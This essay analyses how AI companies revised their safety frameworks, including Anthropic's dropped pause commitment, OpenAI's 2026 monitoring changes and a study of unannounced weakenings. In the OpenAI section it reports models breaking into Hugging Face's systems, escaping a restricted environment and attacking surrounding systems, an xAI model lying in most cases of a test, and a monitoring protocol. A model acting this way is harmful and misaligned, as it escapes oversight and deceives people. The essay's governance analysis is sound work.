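Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep a promise it now considered foolish. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected to what Anthropic's staff had told people about the policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't keep out state-backed hackers.

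In a public exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. Hubinger has since explained that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. That is a fair reading of his words, since the policy always had a revision clause. But someone who asks whether a company will pause also wants to know whether it will change the conditions when it reaches them.

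Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supported version 3.0 but conceded that the first version and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He blamed "pretty poor judgement", including his own. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, who had consistently described a weaker commitment to him.

That consistency is some evidence that temptation didn't change Karnofsky's view of the pause. He had recommended escape clauses before he joined the company, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. But he did change his mind about commitments in general, and now thinks binding ones are harder to get right than he had believed. He also says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version of the policy if he had agreed that loosening it later would be dishonourable.

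Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people relied partly on promises like these when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or how much to support it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said the company and its staff had also used the policy to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but said Anthropic had expected it to make regulation more likely. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Much of Habryka's evidence does come from private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

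The two sides disagree most sharply about whether companies should be penalized at all for revising a commitment. Karnofsky thinks that anger at every change makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that this anger was what enforced the commitments. He thinks that if a company expects no public backlash for revising its promises, they become statements of intent, and he wants Anthropic's staff to say "intending" instead of "committed". He still gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

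Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. But they doubt that Anthropic would face the same outcry for admitting to unacceptable risk in a report as for breaking a promise to pause. They also say Anthropic could easily have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals. They worried less than others about losing the pause commitment partly because they had never expected Anthropic to honour it. That is a reason to prefer the new text, but it also supports Habryka's complaint that the old text misled people.

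### Applying the treaty conditions to Anthropic

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention doesn't cover companies, but its conditions help to separate Anthropic's good reasons from its weaker ones.

Anthropic's case is strongest on the requirement that circumstances have changed fundamentally. When it wrote the first policy, its models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could write and run code and carry out long tasks on their own, while American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A sceptic can reply that some governments did act. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic counts this among the old policy's successes.

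Competition does not meet the condition that the parties must not have foreseen the change. METR's September 2023 guidance discussed what a careful developer should do if others rushed ahead, and Anthropic's first policy included a footnote about emergencies involving a reckless actor. Anthropic also says it recognised at the time that it would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by the time they were needed.

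Anthropic's best answer is that it foresaw the risk of acting alone but not how little its tests would prove. It found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", which a company can learn only by running the tests. The International Court of Justice gave little weight to Hungary's similar argument about new ecological knowledge, because the treaty contained articles for adapting to such knowledge. Anthropic's policy also had a revision clause, which the company used. It remains unclear whether ambiguous tests justified removing the pause or only changing what triggered it.

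The strongest case for removing the pause commitment is Karnofsky's argument that fear of a pause distorts safety assessments. If he is right, changing the trigger for a pause would not fix the problem. One can reply that independent reviewers could have addressed the distortion more directly, even if Anthropic had to wait for them.

It is harder to decide whether restraint by others was an essential basis of the promise. Anthropic can point to its original plan, in which rivals would copy the policy and governments would later take over. Without that hope, a promise to stop alone would have made much less sense. But the first policy's condition about other developers covered only an extreme emergency. Many who relied on the promise thought its whole point was that Anthropic would stop even if others didn't, and under treaty law, an assumption that only one side made doesn't count. The hope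 also came partly true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by the time of the revision, eleven companies besides Anthropic had one, including those two.

Anthropic may have helped to cause the change. Mowshowitz points out that its Claude models were clearly at the frontier by early 2026, although many supporters had believed that it wouldn't push the frontier forward. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Critics add that Anthropic's leaders made a pause less likely by disparaging the idea in public, and then cited the lack of political support for one. In the company's defence, its rivals had their own reasons to hurry. Building strong models also broke no promise in the policy, so the treaty rule's exclusion, which covers only changes that result from a party's own breach, wouldn't apply. But Anthropic still can't blame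 the race entirely on others.

The remaining condition is that the change must radically transform the obligation. A company loses more by pausing when competition is harder, but a pause commitment already involves stopping while others carry on, just as Iceland had already agreed to go to court. Anthropic has a better argument if its safeguards were unachievable, because a pause with no foreseeable end is a different undertaking from a few months' delay to finish the security work. The strength of that argument depends on whether SL4 was achievable, and the company's published evidence on this is thin.

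Anthropic also gave outsiders no time to object. According to Thomas, many of its employees had access to drafts close to version 3.0 for at least three months, the minimum notice that Article 65 requires between states. The company could have published one of those drafts and invited criticism without delaying the revision.

Anthropic would probably lose this case before the judges who ruled against Hungary. Losing wouldn't prove bad faith, because Article 62 determines only whether a party is entitled to leave, and a party can have honest reasons without being entitled. Hungary, for instance, may well have been right about its drinking water. Article 62's conditions do show that some of Anthropic's reasons were better than others. Ambiguous test results were new information, but a pause commitment is supposed to withstand competition.

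People inside the company weighed the two explanations differently. Karnofsky stressed the design flaws, while Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Both explanations can be sincere, but Kaplan's fits the definition of convenient abandonment much better.

### Eight days before a launch

The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 revision looks worse. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal a model. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Without the change, Anthropic might have had to delay the launch or break its own rule.

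Karnofsky says people had disagreed about what the standard required, and he thinks stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. He also thinks Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its main new security measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The company therefore settled on a requirement it probably already met, about a week before the requirement began to matter.

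Anthropic's argument that thieves were not the main biological danger may still be sound, even if the timing was convenient. Waiting three months would not have weakened the argument, and it would have removed any advantage for that launch. Because Anthropic did not wait, the timing is moderately strong evidence that it made the change for convenience.

Anthropic made the February 2026 revision before declaring that any model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and when no breach was known to be imminent. But a company that looks ahead can also abandon a promise early for convenience, and Karnofsky wrote at the time that the last possible moment might come quite soon. Nine months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It had redefined that threshold twice by then, so nobody can say exactly when the old policy would have required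 a pause. The revision probably came months rather than years before the old promise would have become hard to keep.

### OpenAI's August 2026 changes

OpenAI changed its rules after an accident. In the summer of 2026, agents in one of its tests of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

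A different model then triggered one of OpenAI's existing commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. For hacking, Critical includes finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI couldn't rule out this level of capability for Astra, its next major model. The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. The if-then commitment worked roughly as its designers intended, and OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical level.

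The main steps followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Judged Astra to be Critical and its safeguards good enough for release |
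| 20 September | Began a second pause after a research model escaped a restricted environment |
| 1 October | Ended the second pause |

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept a significant number of other Astra projects on hold until they met the new standard.

OpenAI's new practices were stricter than its old ones, which had concentrated monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for every model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system reports a likely breach of a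 critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI must therefore pause when its staff are unsure, whereas Anthropic's Appendix A allows Anthropic to continue when it is unsure about its rivals.

OpenAI did not immediately write its stricter practices into its framework. In August, it said it would "evolve" the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and release. Unless the company writes these practices into a framework, it can relax them without amending anything.

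OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. On 18 August its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", and ten days later it restarted its largest run. The company did publish specific evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that within weeks another model had got out of a restricted training environment. The August controls were an improvement, but they weren't enough to keep every model contained.

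OpenAI had loosened its framework the year before, when it added its clause about careless rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had until then ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI didn't rely on the clause for Astra, whose safeguards it judged sufficient under the ordinary rules. But in July 2026 it dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework. According to The Next Web, the company described this as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

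The August changes still fit the definition of honest updating well. OpenAI had learned that its models could do damage during testing, long before release, and it adopted burdensome rules to deal with that. The treaty rule about self-inflicted changes would stop a company from using its own accident as an excuse to do less, but OpenAI used the accident as a reason to do more. It also had a selfish reason, because a company whose model has just broken into another firm benefits from looking careful. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. Outsiders can't verify that, but they can see that the rules became stricter.

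### Anthropic slows down without a promise

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its policy didn't require the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident or credible sign of one had prompted the delay.

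*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects. The company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This gives staff time to find problems in the model before it is used that way.

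These steps weaken one argument for the February revision. Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy, and Kaplan had said that stopping would help nobody. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down alone to work on the security of its weights, the same area in which it had dropped its most demanding promise. This is consistent with Karnofsky's position, since he always allowed that a unilateral pause might make sense in some circumstances and objected only to promising one in advance. But the delay shows that competition doesn't rule out every unilateral pause, and a promise to delay for a limited period might have been feasible all along.

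People disagree about how much the delay will achieve. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in December 2026 and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week gap in one company's schedule can have little effect on when anyone reaches a dangerous capability, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. The delay can still make Anthropic's own model safer, which was its stated purpose.

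In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The November delay, at six weeks, is probably too short to meet that standard. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. Mowshowitz had earlier placed more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. The delay is such a stand, but Anthropic remains just as free to decide otherwise next time.

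### What later conduct reveals about motive

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to make it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Anthropic revised its policy honestly or for convenience. If an honest company had a 60 percent chance of announcing a delay like this one and a convenience-seeking company had a 40 percent chance, the announcement would raise the estimate of honesty only from 50 to 60 percent. If the delay lost the company its lead, the chances might be much lower, say 30 percent for the honest company and 3 percent for the other, and the estimate would rise to about 91 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a brief delay that the company chose for itself can't establish its motive.

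Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. In June it argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days earlier the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A listing could push a company toward speed or caution, since some investors want faster launches and others fear a disaster or a lawsuit.

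On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February revision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement is good evidence that dropping the pause commitment hurt Anthropic's reputation for at least nine months. It isn't evidence about why Anthropic dropped the commitment, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster and can hardly have shared one view of the company's motives. Anthropic announced its delay twelve days after the statement, but the delay began in November, so the company may have decided on it before the statement appeared.

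Amodei's proposals for new laws count somewhat more in the company's favour. Williams and Freund had argued that if Anthropic believed that only joint action could work, it should push harder for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI improves itself and control the pace of frontier development. A company that only wanted to be free of constraints would have little reason to ask for these. The proposals fit the explanation Anthropic gave in February, although a law that binds everyone also puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage to its rivals than a promise that binds only itself.

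On the evidence so far, the February revision was partly honest updating and partly convenient abandonment. Anthropic had learned that its tests were ambiguous and that the threat of a pause distorted them. But it went further than those lessons required by removing the pause instead of handing the decision to someone else. It also cited competition, the pressure it had promised to resist. Outsiders can't tell how much that pressure also shaped its leaders' view of the tests, and leaders whose judgement had shifted couldn't tell either.

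January may bring better evidence. Amodei has said he could extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An extension while a rival launched a stronger model would be expensive and hard to explain as publicity. Restarting on schedule would be much weaker evidence, because Anthropic decides whether its own progress is good enough.

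## Can outsiders see when a safety commitment has been weakened?

Anthropic announced that it had dropped its pause commitment, so people could argue about its reasons. But one revision of a safety framework can alter dozens of smaller commitments that the announcement doesn't mention. Rivals, employees and legislators can't object to a change they haven't noticed, so publicity restrains a developer only if outsiders can find out what it changed.

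The old and new texts are usually both public, so a patient reader can compare them line by line. But most people rely on the developer's own account of the revision, such as an announcement or changelog. Zhu measured how much those accounts leave out.

### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Five of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had published only one version, which left seven with revisions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and left out most Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, because a redline already shows every edit.

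Zhu looked for each commitment from the earlier version in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. The comparison produced 710 entries, including commitments that appeared only in the later version.

A change counted as material if it altered any of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what the developer must do after a given result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength isn't.

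Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. These examples show the three possible answers:

| Change | Developer's account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta may now release high-risk models once safeguards have reduced the risk | The changelog describes a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
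| Microsoft will discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI no longer promises to keep enabling outside research and government access | None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions it | Silent |

The strict measure counts partly announced changes as silent, while the lenient measure counts only changes that the company's published account of the revision doesn't mention at all. Both measures exclude xAI's four revisions, because xAI published no account of them, and cover the other eight revisions.

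### What the accounts left out

Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64 percent were silent on the strict measure and 30 percent on the lenient one. The difference is 134 changes for which the developer named the general subject but did not say how it had changed. The strict rate ranged from 48 percent for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision to 86 percent for Microsoft's.

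These figures depend on how finely you divide a document. If a changelog omits a rewritten paragraph, counting that paragraph as three commitments records three unannounced changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The higher, per-commitment figures are the relevant ones for someone relying on a particular promise.

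Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same name. Most of the edits fixed links or typos, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework's scope by deleting words, so the framework no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones.

### Anthropic's version 3.0, commitment by commitment

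Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained 69 commitments, and only nine of them reached version 3.0 without a material change. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and added 26, making 86 material changes in all. It published an account of about 14,000 words instead of a redline, with only three separately listed items.

Zhu judged that this account announced 28 of the 86 changes, partly announced 31 and left out 27. On the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 58 were silent.

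The end of the pause commitment counts as announced, since Anthropic explained it at length. The removal of a promise to delete a model's weights as a last resort also counts as announced. Anthropic didn't mention that promise, but it said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu accepted this as covering the removal. This generous reading makes the strict measure less strict than its name suggests.

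One of the partly announced changes concerned when Anthropic must test a model thoroughly. Version 2.2 required a full assessment after a performance jump equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing power, or after six months' worth of other improvements. Anthropic announced that Risk Reports would appear every three to six months, but did not announce that it had removed the performance trigger.

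In one of the silent changes, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It had also promised to develop plans for security audits, which it expected to include testing by renowned outside experts. A looser version of that promise now appears in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, but Anthropic does not connect the two in its account of version 3.0.

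The count gives every change the same weight, but none of these omissions matters as much as the pause commitment. Anyone who read the announcement learned the most important fact about version 3.0. However, a reader could have read all 14,000 words without learning whether outside experts would still test Anthropic's security.

### Why most changes loosen a commitment

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This doesn't show that developers acted in bad faith.

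The percentage leaves out commitments that stayed the same and those that were added. Developers loosened about 43 percent of the commitments in their earlier versions and kept or strengthened the rest. They loosened 230 commitments and strengthened or added about 250, though nearly a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. Zhu's rules also increase the count of weakenings, because a change that tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another counts as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the figure is 70 percent.

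Honest updating could also produce mostly weakenings. Developers wrote their first frameworks for models that nobody had built yet. If they were cautious and required more than turned out to be useful, most honest corrections would loosen something. Competition also pushes developers to loosen commitments, so the percentage of weakenings can't show whether honest updating or competition caused them.

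How developers describe their changes is more revealing, because an honest developer has no obvious reason to be less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though it was only two points in Anthropic's version 3.0. On the lenient measure, the overall gap shrinks to three points, with 33 percent of weakenings silent and 30 percent of strengthenings. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they more often left the weakening's direction or content vague.

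Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that people writing a changelog record broad themes and overlook changes to individual commitments. That would explain gaps, but not why weakenings would be left out more often than other changes. The second, which fits the pattern better, is that organisations present a better picture to outsiders than their conduct supports. Zhu still draws no conclusion about intent, since changelog writers may simply be keen on the new measures. It is also clear that a new measure is an addition, whereas "revised the testing schedule" could describe either a strengthening or a weakening.

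### How far to trust the counts

Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first round of coding under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Further runs of Claude repeated the work, and Zhu settled the disagreements. No second person coded any entries independently. Zhu, who wrote the rules and held the hypothesis, also made the final decisions, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study.

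The models mostly agreed with the final codes on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed much less on whether a developer had announced the change fully or only partly. There, two other versions of Claude scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

This uncertainty affects the lenient rate most. Rechecking the disputed entries cut it from 53 to 30 percent, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate treats those two categories alike, so it fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

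The evidence that developers are vaguer about weakenings is also less firm than it looks. According to the statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, but the test treats all 241 changes as independent. Changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog, and Zhu warns elsewhere in the study that this kind of test overstates its precision in such cases. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether 64 percent is unusually high for documents of this kind.

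### Unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found examples of the same problem before Zhu counted them. It scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, and both loosened commitments without a clear explanation.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might show vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast. In September 2025 it replaced the 2020 to 2024 baseline with "historical rates" and gave no figure, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. It also replaced the names of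 three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes can be innocent. A company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, or learn that the original commitment was badly calibrated. Anthropic had trouble defining a similar threshold, which makes an innocent explanation believable for Google DeepMind's doubling threshold. But without a figure, outsiders have less basis for disputing the company's judgement that a model is below the threshold.

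Stelling and colleagues contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with extensive public reasoning. But on the strict measure, Zhu counts two-thirds of the changes in version 3.0 as silent, so a company can explain its main decision well and still not identify most of what it changed.

### Watching the companies

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a public monitor called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It also checks whether companies follow their published rules, so it can catch violations that comparing versions of a policy would miss.

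In August 2025, xAI set a rule that a model could not lie in half or more of the cases in a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied in 71.9 percent of cases. The company said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could identify the apparent breach only because the rule contained a number. Zhu found that xAI replaced the numerical limit in June 2026 with general criteria for acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

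A changelog won't reveal that a company has loosened a rule by reinterpreting it instead of amending it, as OpenAI did in its February 2026 dispute with critics. The company had rated a coding model as High in hacking ability, which under its Preparedness Framework seemed to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Critics cited by Gallagher thought the wording was clear.

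Gallagher's essay collects cases in which the Midas Project thinks companies fell short, so it can't show how often companies keep their rules. The monitoring also depends on a few outsiders continuing it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must review their frameworks every year, and if they materially change one, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

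New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same rule. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies from January 2027. Developers must also describe how they revisit their frameworks, including any criteria that trigger an update. This in effect requires a revision clause, but developers decide how demanding it is. Illinois adds an outside check, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must pay for a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with the framework rules, including the duty to justify changes.

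Both states also forbid a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. This probably covers an invented justification, so a developer that lies about its reasons takes a legal risk. A vague justification is much safer for the developer because it contains little that anyone could prove false.

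None of these rules requires a developer to wait before acting on a change. The 30-day period starts when the change is made, so on a plain reading a company could lower a security standard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. As Gallagher complains, nothing in the laws stops a company from weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient.

A company can also choose which document the duty covers. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. The law therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to justify removing the pause commitment from that policy, though the company gave its reasons.

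The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, formally requires more. Zhu reports that signatories must attach a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and must give each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. But the AI Office treats what it receives as confidential under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The public is entitled only to high-level summaries, and only when publishing them is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office could therefore compare every version, but outsiders might not see the changelog at all.

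### Reasons are not a list of changes

A developer's stated reason for revising its framework can be general enough to cover any number of changes. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic revised the risk tiers for all four categories of risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework. It wrote in the changelog that it did this "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That may be true, but readers can't tell from it whether any tier became easier or harder to reach. By September they also couldn't check the earlier versions, because Anthropic had withdrawn them from the site that hosted them.

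SB 53's duty to justify revisions hasn't visibly improved matters. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after. The rise isn't evidence that the law made things worse, because there are so few revisions and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups.

Zhu proposes that developers should also have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it, in a form readers can check against the text. This would make publicity a stronger deterrent. In the earlier example, an abandoner who would gain 10 from a revision and lose 20 if exposed is deterred only when the chance of exposure is above one half. If outsiders relied on the developer's account and spotted only 30 percent of weakenings, the chance of exposure couldn't exceed 30 percent, even if they saw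 through every excuse they examined, and that is too low to deter the abandoner. Critics find some changes on their own, especially the big ones, so the list would matter most for smaller commitments.

The best evidence that a complete list of changes helps comes from Anthropic's version 3.1, which Zhu traced separately. The redline marked all five material changes, while the prose accounts Anthropic published alongside it left two of them silent on the strict measure, though five changes is a very small sample. The evidence that a longer changelog helps is weaker. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to have lower silent rates, but the relationship almost disappears after adjusting for the number of changes in each revision. A list of twelve items still omits a great deal if the developer made 42 changes.

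Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the duty, but this seems too lenient for a major rewrite. A redline of version 3.0 would have struck out most of the old policy and inserted a new one, leaving readers to work out which new sentence replaced which old promise. Even with the short redline for version 3.1, readers couldn't tell whether two of the five changes loosened or tightened anything.

A list should take little work to produce. A developer's staff know most of what they meant to change, and a language model can search for changes they overlooked, as Claude did for Zhu. The bigger problem is that the developer would decide which changes were material and whether each one strengthened or weakened the commitment. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, and a company could describe a lower standard as a clarification. It could also place a serious weakening in the middle of 86 entries.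 Outsiders can challenge a misleading entry only if they can still read the old text, so the duty would also have to include keeping every earlier version public.

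## What would a revision procedure need in order to tell the two apart?

A complete list of changes would show outsiders what a developer had loosened, but it wouldn't stop the developer from loosening it for a bad reason, so the revision procedure has to do that. Such procedures have the longest track record in constitutions, which have to let a country correct its basic rules without letting whoever is in power rewrite them for their own benefit.

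### An election between two votes

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can amend the constitution only by approving the same wording twice, with a general election in between. Under *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the main part of the constitution, at least nine months must pass between the day a proposal first reaches the chamber and the election. The committee on the constitution can waive this minimum if five-sixths of its members agree. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the two votes are meant to leave time to reflect and think through the consequences.

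Because the delay includes an election, a government that wants to change the rules to help itself win that election gets the change too late, and other people may be in charge by then.

Norway has a similar rule with a longer gap. According to the Storting's *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution* (2026), members of the Storting, Norway's parliament, can propose an amendment only in the first three years of a four-year term. The next parliament votes on it in one of its own first three years, and adoption requires a two-thirds majority. In February 2026 the Storting considered four proposals and adopted none of them. One would have abolished the monarchy, and the other three would have changed how the Storting handles amendments.

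Sweden can amend its constitution much faster. The Riksdag first approved a package on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association on 20 May 2026 and gave its final approval on 11 November, according to its *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Both votes needed only a simple majority, so a coalition that wins two elections in a row can change almost anything in the constitution.

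That will end in April 2027. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026) records a vote on 4 November to require half of all members at the first vote and two-thirds at the second. The Riksdag adopted this stricter rule under the easier one, but at least 243 of its 349 members voted for it, more than the 233 that the new rule would have required.

It is less clear that voters use the election to judge amendments. Greece also holds an election between the two stages. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) argues that it hardly affects opinion on the amendments, because Greeks vote on the parties' general programmes. In Sweden, a third of the members of parliament can force a separate referendum on election day, but according to ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy*, nobody has used this power.

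The public can't vote out an AI company's board, but a company can copy the election's other effect by never applying a loosened rule to the launch that prompted the change.

### Rules that no majority can change

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, goes further. Article 79 requires two-thirds of both houses to approve any amendment and forbids some amendments altogether (translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection). The ban, known as the "eternity clause," protects human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states, among other things. Unlike a two-thirds rule, such a ban guards against a mistake that almost everyone shares.

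Article 79 also requires that an amendment expressly change the text. Before 1933, German parliaments often passed laws that conflicted with the constitution but left its wording unchanged, much as a company can reinterpret a safety rule without amending it.

The eternity clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects, though most German lawyers read it as if it did. No clause can physically stop a country from replacing its constitution, and most constitutions are eventually replaced.

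### Do easily amended constitutions last longer?

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found that national constitutions since 1789 had lasted 17 years on average and that only 19 percent reached fifty years. They estimated how likely amendment was under each constitution's procedure, using details such as how many bodies had to agree and by what majority. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

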